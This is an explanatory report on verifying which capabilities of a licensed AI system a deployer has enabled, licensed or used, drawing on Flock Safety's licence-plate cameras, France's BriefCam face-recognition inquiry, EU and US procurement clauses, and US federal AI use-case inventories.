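# Verifying which capabilities of a licensed AI system a deployer has switched on

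## What it means for a capability to be switched on

Most organisations license artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead of building them. The product that a police force, hospital or bank licenses can usually do more than the buyer wants, or more than the law lets the buyer do with it. Someone then has to find out which functions are on and whether anybody has used them. Sometimes checking a settings page is enough, but another company may control the page, and the settings may have been different last month. People also use "on" in several senses, and sometimes choose the one that suits them.

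The vendor is the company that makes or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that licenses and uses it. The verifier is whoever checks a claim about the system, whether an auditor, a regulator, a court, a customer or the vendor itself. A capability is something distinct the system can do, such as recognising faces, reading the web or drafting a report. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. It also defines a system's "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A capability can therefore fall within the intended purpose even if a particular deployer has promised not to use it.

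*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in operation, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, from verification, which gives the regulator grounds to believe that account. A deployer's statement that face recognition is off is part of the account, and the verifier's job is to supply grounds for believing it.

### Why products carry capabilities nobody asked for

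Because vendors sell software in bundles, a customer can acquire an AI capability without doing anything. From January 2025, Microsoft automatically gave existing subscribers to its Personal and Family office plans new features that included Copilot, its AI assistant, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. Britain's competition regulator opened a case in July 2026 over whether customers got clear information about their options (CMA, *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*, 2026). The Australian regulator has gone to court, alleging that Microsoft misled subscribers about the availability of a "Classic" plan and that many renewed at a higher price with Copilot included (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*). Both cases concern household subscriptions and neither regulator has won,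 but nobody disputes that Microsoft gave existing subscribers Copilot automatically.

Updates and defaults can also switch on capabilities for organisations that have taken no action. Business customers of Copilot, a programming assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, previously needed an administrator to turn on each new AI model by hand. Under GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), announced at the end of July, most newly released models are on from 26 August unless the customer opts out.

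It is harder to determine how common this is across the industry. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) spent four months collecting 90 examples of AI-related changes in 53 software interfaces, all in products that had previously worked without generative AI. One strategy they identified was imposing AI use by default. On Snapchat, for instance, the AI assistant stayed at the top of the conversation list and users could not remove it. They gathered the examples from their own tools, acquaintances and social media, and they decline to draw percentages from them, so the collection shows that the practice exists in many large vendors' products but not how often it occurs.

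The same applies to other IT systems. Security control CM-7 from NIST, the US standards institute, says that functions systems provide by default may be unnecessary and that organisations should consider removing or disabling those they do not use (reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-7 Mappings*). To do this, an organisation must know what it has. A February 2026 Ernst & Young poll of 500 US technology and business executives, cited by TechTarget, found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight.

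### Five states of a capability

Suppose a city transport authority buys a video-analysis product for 100 workstations, with one licence for each. The vendor ships the same software to every customer, so all 100 copies include face recognition. Face recognition costs extra, and the authority has paid for it on 40 workstations. An administrator turned it on for 25 of those as a trial. Thirteen of the 25 belong to staff whose accounts lack permission to search the camera archive, which leaves 12 people who can currently run a face search. The system's records for the past three months contain face searches by three of them.

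| State | What has to be true | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The software contains the capability | 100 |
| Licensed | The deployer has paid for it | 40 |
| Enabled | The settings turn it on | 25 |
| Reachable | Some user can actually get to it | 12 |
| Used | Somebody has exercised it | 3 |

The authority's spokesman might tell a journalist one of three things. "We do not have it" is false for every workstation if "have" means present, and false for 40 if it means bought. "It is off" is true of 75 workstations and false of 25. "We never used it" is false because three people did. If they had not, it would have been true for at least the three months on record, though 12 people could have made it false with one click. A verifier who accepts one of these claims in place of another has not checked the claim in question. The distinction between having a capability, switching it on and using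 it was central to the French BriefCam affair, in which police forces held video-analysis software that included face recognition.

The gap between having a capability and using it is also large in practice. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* reported more than 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365, the company's office suite, but just over 20 million with the full paid Copilot. It also cited survey estimates that 20% to 30% of those Copilot seats were used weekly, or roughly 4 to 6 million people. The number of Copilot licences has since risen, and Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) put it above 30 million in July. The usage rate is a second-hand survey figure and deserves less weight than the seat counts. Even so, inferring use from licences would have been wrong for most seats.

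Unlike the invented numbers, real ones may not shrink at every step. A free trial can enable a capability that nobody has licensed. Hiding a button may leave the processing behind it running. TechTarget points out that software may still send information to an outside company's model after a customer turns an AI feature off. The people who use a capability may also not work for the deployer.

### Claims about the present, the past and the future

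The claim "face recognition is off" describes the system at one moment. A verifier can test it by inspecting the setting, provided they do so soon and check every place where the setting could differ.

A claim about the past ("it was off all last year") needs records that go back far enough. Every piece of evidence has a coverage window, the period for which it can show anything. Police in Mountain View, California, used cameras from the vendor Flock Safety that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that Flock turned on a "nationwide" search setting for one camera from August to November 2024, without the police's permission or knowledge, and that several federal agencies searched its data. Flock kept no records for those months, so neither the company nor a later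 audit can determine whether the searches gave any agency plate information.

A deployer's claim that a capability will stay off is a promise, and no inspection can confirm it. A verifier can at most find out how easily the promise could fail, and whether it could fail without anyone deciding to break it. GitHub's new default is an example. On 25 August 2026, a customer could truthfully report that a model its administrators had never configured was off. The next day, the label changed from "unconfigured" to "inherits default", and the model became available to the customer's users unless the customer had opted out. If an administrator switches the general policy a year later, every model labelled "inherits default" switches with it at once, even though nobody has touched the model's own setting. Only models explicitly set to "disabled" are unaffected. Windows has a similar arrangement. Microsoft's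 *Temporary enterprise feature control* explains that some new features arrive in updates but stay off on devices whose updates an organisation manages by policy, until one of several conditions is met, such as the installation of the annual update that enables them.

It often helps to ask why a capability is off. Someone may have chosen that setting, or it may be off only because the default has not changed yet.

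### Where the system runs

When a product runs on the deployer's own servers, the deployer's staff control the switch and keep the records, although the vendor may have to issue a licence key before the switch works. A verifier with access to the building can examine everything, but the deployer can alter or delete any of it before the verifier arrives.

Other products run on the vendor's computers, and the deployer's staff use them over the internet. In this arrangement, both the vendor and the deployer may be able to switch a capability on or off. Mountain View's police had some control, since they disabled a "statewide" search function as soon as they found it, on 5 January 2026. But that function had let Flock open 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the police had never approved. *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (Mountain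 View Voice, 2026) reports the police chief's account that Flock gave no notice when the nationwide setting was turned on or when it was turned off. The vendor is also responsible for keeping the records, and may fail to keep them.

A deployer may instead write its own application and send requests to a vendor's model through a programming interface, which lets one program call another. The vendor decides which models and tools the deployer's account may call. The deployer's code specifies which of these each request uses, so one request can include web access and the next can leave it out. There may be no settings page that lists the capability. Records are split between the vendor, which has the requests that reached it, and the deployer, which knows which employee or customer prompted them.

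European law reflects this split. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers of "high-risk" systems (a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring and policing) to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The duty is therefore narrower for a deployer whose vendor holds the logs. It is not yet in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

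### Settings, logs, hashes and signatures

An administration interface is the set of screens, or the programming interface, through which people read and change a system's settings. Large products have several levels of these settings. In GitHub Models, a service that offers AI models to programmers, the administrators of an enterprise can turn the service on everywhere, turn it off everywhere, or select "No policy", which leaves the decision to administrators of the organisations inside the enterprise (GitHub, 2025). A verifier who sees "No policy" at the enterprise level therefore needs to check the organisations' settings. Labels can also change meaning. When GitHub introduced these choices, it moved every enterprise on the old "Enabled" option to "No policy", so "Enabled" refers to different settings in screenshots taken before and after the change.

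A log is a time-stamped record of what happened in a system. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, uses the phrase "automatic recording of events". A usage log may contain every face search and the name of the account that ran it, but it might not record changes to settings. Without those changes, the log may not show that a capability was on for a year if nobody tried it.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, a string of fixed length that a program computes from the file's contents. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that the common method SHA-256 produces 256 bits whatever the file's size, and that changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. NIST's *hash function* entry also requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose a verifier approves a settings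 file in March and keeps its hash. If the file has the same hash in June, it is identical to the approved version. A different hash shows that the file changed but not how. Even a matching hash doesn't prove that the running system reads that file.

A digital signature ties data to whoever produced them. The signer uses a private key, a secret number, to compute the signature, usually from a hash of the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides proof of origin and proof that nobody has altered the data since, and makes it harder for the signer to deny having signed them. It does not keep the data secret or make them true, so a vendor can sign an incomplete log and the signature will still be valid. In remote attestation, hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI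 announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected, so they are safer for evidence that must stand for years.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A verifier can pass a capability that is on, or report one that is off.

An audit can miss a capability that is switched on if it checks the wrong users. Mountain View's police regularly audited their camera system, but the chief told the Mountain View Voice that the audits had largely concentrated on searches by the department's own officers (*Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data*, 2026). More than 250 outside agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches through the statewide function over more than a year, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability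 Board (2026), an oversight body in a nearby city. The chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the city council voted to end the contract on 24 February.

Checking too small a sample has the same effect, especially when the state being checked for is rare. In the transport authority's case, a verifier who opens the settings of five workstations chosen at random has about a 23% chance of missing all 25 on which face recognition is enabled. If the verifier instead checks the histories of five workstations for actual use, the chance of missing all three users is about 86%.

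The opposite error usually comes from confusing one state with another. The verifier finds face recognition in the installed software, or on an invoice, and reports that the deployer runs it. The deployer then faces an investigation or loses a lawful tool. Mountain View's own statement credits the cameras with helping officers investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. The city gave up the cameras because of a real breach, but a mistaken finding could have led to the same loss.

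How sure a verifier should be before reporting a capability depends on the harm each kind of error would do. If missing a capability that is on does harm *M* and reporting one that is off does harm *F*, then reporting does less expected harm whenever the probability that the capability is on exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 10% if a missed capability is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. Nobody has values for *M* and *F* to hand, and a verifier can often answer "undetermined" and keep looking. But because the threshold depends on these harms, one standard of proof will not suit every capability.

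The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. A false alarm harms the deployer, who knows about it at once and will contest it. A missed capability first harms outsiders, such as the Mountain View drivers whose plates strangers could search, and they may not find out for years. When the deployer also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's mistakes will probably tend to favor passing the deployer.

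## Writing the claim and securing the right to check it

A verifier can check a claim only if evidence could show it to be false and the verifier has permission to collect that evidence. Both conditions are easiest to arrange before the deployer signs the contract. In March 2026, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board reviewed a proposed contract with Flock Safety, the vendor whose cameras Mountain View had just abandoned, and warned the city council that the city's leverage was "highest before signing".

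### From a promise to a checkable claim

Suppose the transport authority with 100 workstations promises its passengers that "facial recognition will not be used". The promise doesn't specify who is bound by it, so it is unclear whether a search by the vendor's support staff or a neighbouring police force would break it. "Used" covers only one of the five states, so 12 employees could keep their access to face searches. The promise has no stated time period. "Facial recognition" might mean searching an archive for one person, or only finding faces to blur them, which the authority may want to do for privacy. And if the authority keeps no record of searches, there may never be evidence that it broke the promise.

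A stronger clause could read:

> "Face matching" means any function, under any product name, that compares a face in an image or video with another face to find a person or confirm their identity. From delivery until the contract ends, the Authority will keep face matching disabled on all 100 workstations and on every server that processes its video, in the installed software version and every later one. No account may have permission to run it, including accounts held by the vendor or by other agencies. The Authority breaches this clause if a settings export, a change record, a usage log or a test shows face matching enabled, reachable or used at any time in that period. The Authority must report any day for which it lacks records. More than three such days in a year count as a breach.

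The definition is based on what the function does, because a vendor can rename a feature or move it into another package. Blurring is still permitted because it doesn't compare faces. The clause mentions servers because changing the workstations alone might not stop the processing. It applies to later versions because an update could otherwise add face matching that the promise didn't cover.

The clause doesn't promise that face matching is absent or unlicensed. To promise absence truthfully, the authority would have to buy a different product.

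The sentence about missing records is there because a deployer with something to hide would otherwise do better to lose the log than to keep it. Treating every missing day as a breach, however, would penalize an honest deployer for each server failure. Three days is an arbitrary compromise, and the parties could pick another number.

A strict clause also prohibits things that few people would object to. The authority's trial on 25 workstations would have breached this one even if no employee had ever run a search. An authority that wants to run trials should add an exception specifying who approves a trial, how long it can last and where the approval is recorded. Otherwise its staff will probably learn to treat breaches as routine.

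### The terms that make checking possible

A contract mostly gives rights to the parties who sign it. The authority's contract with its vendor lets the authority demand records from the vendor, but a passenger, city council or regulator usually has no such right unless the contract names them or a statute grants it. Each of the following terms therefore has to specify who holds the right.

If new capabilities arrive switched off, an administrator has to turn each one on, and a log can record it. The drawback is that useful features wait until somebody reviews them, which may never happen in a small organisation. The parties can exempt security fixes, but they then have to define what counts as one, or the vendor will decide.

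Consent to new capabilities is a stronger term than notice. Section 2.4 of Berkeley's proposed contract lets Flock, without the customer's consent, make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board blames this section for the silent activation of search functions in Mountain View and elsewhere. It asked the council to require the city's written consent before Flock activates, modifies or expands any feature affecting data access, sharing or lookup. A right to upgrade a platform may not include a right to change who can see a customer's data, so Flock may have lacked permission even under section 2.4. But a customer is better off with a contract that settles the question than having to argue it afterwards. Consent is harder for the vendor to implement than notice, which takes only an email, because the vendor may need a separate switch for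 every customer who can refuse.

Notice of changed settings covers capabilities that the product already has. In Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered shut down, and the police learned of it from a community member, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. An automatic alert might have told them first. Alerts about every setting would bury the important ones, so the contract should list the settings the claim depends on. Alerts also fail when whoever changes the setting controls the alert, which is one reason to require logs too.

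The contract should specify what the logs contain as well as how long they are kept. Checking the authority's claim requires a record of each face search, each change to the relevant settings with the old and new values, and each change of permissions. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template that public bodies can attach to their contracts, requires the supplier to keep the logs under its control for the whole contract and hand them over at the end, with real-time access as an option. The template is less specific about content, covering events that help to identify risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, or that may lead to a "substantial modification" of the system. A supplier could argue that an administrator changing an existing setting does neither. Long retention also raises a privacy problem, because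 search logs show whom the police or the authority looked for. Records of settings changes are small and contain little personal data, so a contract can set a retention period of several years for them and a shorter one for search logs.

Audit rights let the verifier investigate what the logs don't show. Under the European Commission's template, the public body may audit once per calendar year, or in relation to any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interview and open its premises. The public body pays for any outside auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed in its obligations. The public body may publish the conclusions. An annual audit is weak if the auditor looks only at current settings. If a capability was on for three months of the year, an auditor who visits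 on one random day has about a one in four chance of seeing it on, and less if the supplier knows the date in advance.

A read-only account on the administration interface largely removes that problem, since the verifier can check the settings on any day without notice. The account also gives attackers another way in, and the screens may show camera locations or staff names. If a product has no read-only role, the contract can require scheduled exports, which are weaker evidence because the party being checked may prepare them.

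If the product runs on the deployer's own servers, much of the evidence is on the disks. A contract can require the deployer to keep the equipment, or a full copy of the disks, for some months before anyone wipes or removes it. This conflicts with requirements to delete data, which are also sensible. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board, for example, wants Flock to delete all data associated with the city when the contract ends, and to certify the deletion. Depending on how the parties read "all data", this could destroy the only record of which functions were on. The contract should require the vendor to export the settings history and logs before deleting the data.

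Finally, a breach has to have consequences. Berkeley's proposed contract caps Flock's total liability at the previous 12 months' fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program. The city can terminate for a material breach only if Flock fails to cure it within 30 days, and it cannot terminate without cause. A cure period suits a broken camera but is poorly suited to unauthorised activation, because the vendor can "cure" the breach by switching the feature off, while strangers keep whatever they found in the meantime.

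The Berkeley Police Accountability Board proposed minimum penalties that exceed the cost of compliance and are exempt from the cap. These penalties may still be too low, because some breaches go undetected. If compliance costs a vendor *C* and the chance of detection is *p*, a penalty deters a vendor that cares only about money when it exceeds *C* / *p*. With a compliance cost of $40,000 and the annual audit's one in four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $160,000, at least twice what the cap allows. Better access for the verifier raises *p*, so a buyer can negotiate for better access in exchange for a lower penalty.

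### What procurement rules and model clauses require

In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced two memoranda to US federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The second, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and older contracts renewed from that date. It requires terms that let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter, and vendors must provide the necessary access and time. Agencies must also test proposed products before awarding a contract, as far as practicable, which is a good time to list what a product can do.

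M-25-22 is much weaker on individual capabilities. Agencies "should consider", where relevant, requiring notice before a vendor integrates new AI features or components, but they may decide against it, and the memorandum contains no duty to obtain consent. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests spelling corrections, though a word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI would probably be covered. The exclusion is a problem here because an unrequested AI capability is most likely to arrive in an update to ordinary office software.

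M-25-21 imposes minimum risk practices on "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is the primary basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or public safety. These duties depend on how a system is used. A face search that leads to an arrest could well qualify, but a face search function that is enabled and never used produces no output to base a decision on. M-25-22 narrows this gap a little by having agencies identify reasonably foreseeable uses before they buy.

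The newer American instrument is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government. GSA (2026) published a revised draft in June and asked for comments before deciding between a "deviation" from its own regulations and formal rulemaking. It chose the deviation first. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause was issued as a policy effective from 19 October, that contracting officers could use it earlier, and that they may add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through rulemaking, which has not yet happened.

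The clause covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but not face recognition or number-plate reading as such. The March draft was broader and applied to AI capabilities in general (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). But the clause goes further than M-25-22 on office software, because it expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

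Several of its terms would help a verifier. The contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance. The government can run automated assessments of the model for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", a phrase broad enough to include checking whether a forbidden function responds. It can also suspend use at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, which would matter if a vendor claimed a right to upgrade at will. When compliance depends on how a model is configured, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability.

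But these duties apply to the model and its behaviour, and adding a new function needn't weaken a guardrail or degrade anything. The June draft had a more suitable duty, which required 30 days' notice before any planned material change, including a new or replacement model. Will's account of the final clause mentions only the seven-day duty, so it's unclear whether the clause kept the 30-day notice.

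According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause drops out of the contract when the product's language-model functions are neither required, nor accessed by the government, nor used to process government data. Suppose an agency buys a records system with a built-in assistant and means to leave the assistant off. On that summary, the clause may lapse because the agency believes the assistant is unused, and the agency would then lose its right to test that belief. The agency should write its own term to secure that right.

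Even the definition of government data affects what a verifier can see. GSA's March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, counted logs as government-owned outputs, except for purely technical data such as token counts and processing times. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information". A contractor might argue that this exclusion covers records of who switched a function on, so an agency that wants those records should ask for them by name.

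The European template comes closer to covering single capabilities, but only if the buyer lists them. Most of its duties apply to the "AI System", including new versions. An annex lets the buyer list "systems or components of systems", so a buyer could name face matching as a component and describe its permitted use. Without that entry, adding a function counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance with the clauses or changes the system's intended purpose. A new capability that isn't used might do neither. The template is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, is a working document that doesn't reflect an official position of the European Commission.

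Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, thinks the clauses' most significant shortcoming is that they impose no substantive limits on how anyone develops or uses AI. They also leave liability to the main contract. This criticism seems right for checking whether a capability is off, because the clauses give the buyer procedures for checking a promise, but the buyer still has to write the promise and set the consequences for breaking it.

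Buyers of systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category have a lighter template, which also provides for automatic logging, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. Sanchez-Graells points out in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the template's first edition, from 2023, had no default clause on compliance and audit. A buyer who started from that edition could have logs but no right to inspect the system that produced them. The official commentary on the newer clauses, summarised in Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*, suggests including audit mechanisms even when a system poses no clear risk. A buyer can do this by copying the audit article from the full version.

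American local governments can use shared templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network that began with the city of San José. The templates include a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which a vendor describes an AI system. The fact sheet covers the system as a whole, so a city worried about one function would need to add a question about it.

### Cost, trade secrets and weak buyers

Vendors object to the cost. In its comments on the June draft, PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. The objection is partly sound, because detailed logs, customer-specific switches and yearly audits cost money, and vendors will pass much of that cost on to customers. But the expense depends heavily on how many capabilities the contract covers. A deployer that applies the strict terms to face matching but not to spelling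 suggestions needs few extra records. The European rule on audit fees also helps, because it lets a compliant supplier recover its reasonable costs.

The trade-secret objection is strongest when a buyer asks how a system works. An optional article in the European Commission's template, meant for explaining individual decisions, extends to source code and training data, and a vendor has good reason to resist that. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The objection is weaker when the buyer asks only whether a capability is switched on. A verifier can learn that from a settings page and a change log without seeing any code, and it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from it. If a log does reveal something about the product's design, an independent auditor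 can read it under a duty of confidence and report only whether the capability is on, though outsiders then have to trust the auditor. M-25-22 makes a similar compromise. It does not let contracts stop agencies from disclosing a vendor's test results internally, but it gives the public no right to them.

Many buyers can't get these terms, and that is the hardest objection to answer. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board received Flock's contract less than 27 hours before the meeting to consider it, and found nine provisions that needed amending. A small city offered a vendor's standard contract may have to accept it or go without. Even the federal government, through GSA, softened several demands between March and October after contractors complained.

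Buyers with little bargaining power can still negotiate some terms. Oakland approved its Flock contract only after significant amendments, the Berkeley board reports, and at least 42 jurisdictions have ended or paused theirs, which gives the vendor a reason to negotiate. Cities can also copy one another's terms or buy together. A buyer that can win only one or two concessions should probably ask first for a log of settings changes and the right to read it, because consent requirements and penalties do little for a customer who never finds out that a setting changed.

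## Asking the deployer: declarations and usage inventories

A verifier who cannot read logs or enter the deployer's premises can still ask the deployer what it uses. The written answer is called a declaration. A usage inventory combines many such answers into a list of the AI systems and capabilities that an organisation or a whole government uses. Inventories are cheap to compile and cover many systems at once, but their accuracy depends on how much the people answering know and how honest they are.

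### How people compile an inventory

People who compile usage inventories usually combine purchase records, lists of licences and installed versions, questionnaires, and interviews. Each source would give a different result for the transport authority with 100 workstations.

The deployer's invoices would show the 40 face recognition licences only if the vendor charged separately for the function. Comparing a list of installed versions with the vendor's release notes would show that all 100 copies contain it. The answer to a questionnaire might be "yes", "no" or "only a trial", depending on who fills it in and how the question is worded. Interviews with the 12 employees who can run a face search would probably identify the three who have done so, if those three remember and are willing to admit it.

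| Source | States it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Licensed | Free trials, bundled functions, other organisations' systems |
| Licence and version lists | Licensed; present, with the release notes | Whether anyone turned the function on |
| Questionnaires | Whichever state the question names | Whatever the respondent does not know or defines away |
| Interviews | Reachable and used | Forgotten or unlawful use |

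No source in the table includes the setting itself. An administrator may recall whether a function is enabled, but that is still a recollection.

All four sources are poor ways to find capabilities embedded in products the deployer already had. A function that arrives in an update has no separate invoice, and probably no project manager or approval form. Staff also tend to think of a product in terms of what they bought it for. French investigators thought of the video-analysis product BriefCam as a "super video recorder" or a "big magnifying glass", though for about five years some copies could also recognise faces.

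### The BriefCam survey

BriefCam, which the camera maker Canon owns, condenses hours of footage and lets investigators search it by clothing, colour or type of vehicle. The French national police started buying it in 2015, and the gendarmerie, a second national force with military status, followed in 2017. In November 2018 the vendor added face recognition in version 5.3, which let users load up to 500 photographs and search the footage for those faces.

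According to Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024), in *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, the vendor did not specifically tell users about the change. The face recognition function was on by default and stayed on unless an administrator disabled it. French law permits police to use face recognition in only a few situations, and this use was not one of them.

The six inspectors came from three inspectorates of the interior ministry. The minister's office commissioned their inquiry in November 2023, ten days after the investigative outlet Disclose alleged that police were using the function. They began with a census, asking the headquarters of both forces and the Paris police which units had BriefCam or similar software, when they got it, under which licences and for what purpose. They then held about thirty interviews, at headquarters and in local units, and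 spoke to the vendor and its French distributor. Their remit excluded intelligence services and municipal police.

The inspectors relied on asking because they had no technical means of checking. BriefCam's audit log keeps entries for 365 days by default and does not record which function a user activated. They acknowledge that their figures depend on how carefully units kept track over almost ten years, and on the memories of staff who were still there.

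The police declared 177 uses of BriefCam for 2015 to 2023, and the gendarmerie declared 386 for 2022 and 2023 alone. The inspectors treat the total of 563 as a minimum. One declared use involved face recognition. After the riots of summer 2023, investigators loaded photographs of suspects, some from the national criminal records database, and the software found some of those people in street footage. Further inquiries ruled out the involvement of the people it found, and investigators arrested none of them, but the search was still illegal.

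The gendarmerie total works out at about 193 uses a year on 39 licences, and the police total at about 20 a year on 32. Gendarmes may have used the software far more, but police staff had to recall nine years of use and gendarmes only two, so forgetting could explain part of the gap. Three police units account for more than 57% of the police uses, and in two of them, Toulouse and Cergy, administrators had started a file of uses. The inspectors say frequent use led those units to keep a file, but having a file may also have let them declare more of their uses.

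"One in 563" is also a poor estimate of how often officers chose face recognition when they had it. The 563 uses include some from before November 2018, when the function did not yet exist, and some on copies that never received it.

The inspectors found 29 licences that included the function, which they put at 43% of the total. That matches the figures in the body of the report, where the police had 28 working licences out of 32 bought and the gendarmerie bought 39, which makes 67. The summary gives 57 working licences, which would make the share 51%, so the 57 is probably a slip. Some of the 29 could not run a face search because they were on computers without the necessary graphics card.

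### What the evidence can decide about Disclose's allegation

Disclose's *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software* drew on internal ministry documents and a source inside the police. The documents are good evidence that the police had the software and that senior officers knew what it could do. In a November 2022 email, a senior officer listed "license plates, faces" among its features. Another official warned superiors in May 2023 that face matching was prohibited.

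Disclose's evidence of actual use came from one unnamed person, who told its reporters that officers were actively using face recognition without control or judicial authorisation. Disclose quotes the explanation that any officer whose unit has BriefCam can ask to use it by sending in a video or photo. This describes officers' access but doesn't indicate how often anyone used it. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net repeated the claim in *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* but added no independent evidence of face searches.

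Duthe and colleagues call face recognition a "false problem" and write that they became certain of the units' good faith. A survey can't really support that certainty. An officer who declared a face search would be admitting to unlawful collection of personal data. The penal code, as La Quadrature du Net quotes it, punishes this with up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. If officers declared one unlawful search in ten, ten searches would produce one declaration on average. Nobody knows the true rate, so the single declaration is compatible with one search or with dozens.

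The inspectors' circumstantial arguments are better. Fewer than half of the working licences had the function, much of the footage was too poor for it, and people who commit serious crimes often cover their faces, so routine face recognition throughout both forces looks unlikely. But these arguments don't rule out regular use by one or two busy units, which a police source might also call active use.

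The evidence shows that 29 licences included the capability, that it was switched on when delivered, and that investigators used it unlawfully at least once. It also rules out any face search with BriefCam before November 2018, but it can't establish how many there were afterwards.

In June 2025 the interior ministry told parliament, in reply to the deputy Saintoul's written question *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*, that there had been a single illegal use in nearly 600. This answer presented what had been a minimum number of declared uses as the total number of uses. By then the gendarmerie had uninstalled the software, which probably made later checks harder. The data protection authority had meanwhile opened its own inspection, and a forensic examination at Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes in Normandy, checked the installed software directly rather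 than relying on the deployer's answers.

### The US federal inventory

While the French inspectors surveyed one product, the US government asks its agencies every year about all of their AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 "use cases" at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of them had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who had analysed the data, told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA, whose list had grown sharply.

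The inventory lists use cases, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as specific scenarios in which AI serves an agency's mission, its decisions or the public. A function that is enabled but has no assigned purpose is hard to fit into that definition. A use case counts as deployed if the agency is actively authorising or using it, so an entry may refer to a capability that staff use or one they are only allowed to use.

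OMB requires agencies to list AI embedded in other systems. But it lets them certify 20 common kinds of use collectively, including word-processor tools, first drafts, code generation and meeting transcripts, unless a use is "high-impact". An inventory can therefore show that an agency uses AI in word processors, but may not show which product or office is involved. The form has fields for the vendor, the problem the AI should solve and its outputs, but none for the installed version or for functions the agency has left off. A police agency with BriefCam could truthfully have reported searching footage for vehicles without mentioning face recognition.

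The defence department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can withhold some entries from the public. The Justice Department acknowledges its published inventory is incomplete for this reason, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found errors in agencies' AI inventories. In December 2023, GAO reported that five agencies had given comprehensive information about each use case they listed, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the inventory of the IRS, the tax agency, left out some of its AI uses. The IRS listed 126 active use cases in June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, so the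 public could see at most 61.

The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) gives several reasons, including that officials believed they had no AI uses to report for the first three of those years. When an inventory is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the agency has no AI uses or hasn't checked for them. OMB now tries to address this by requiring agencies without AI to post a notice saying so.

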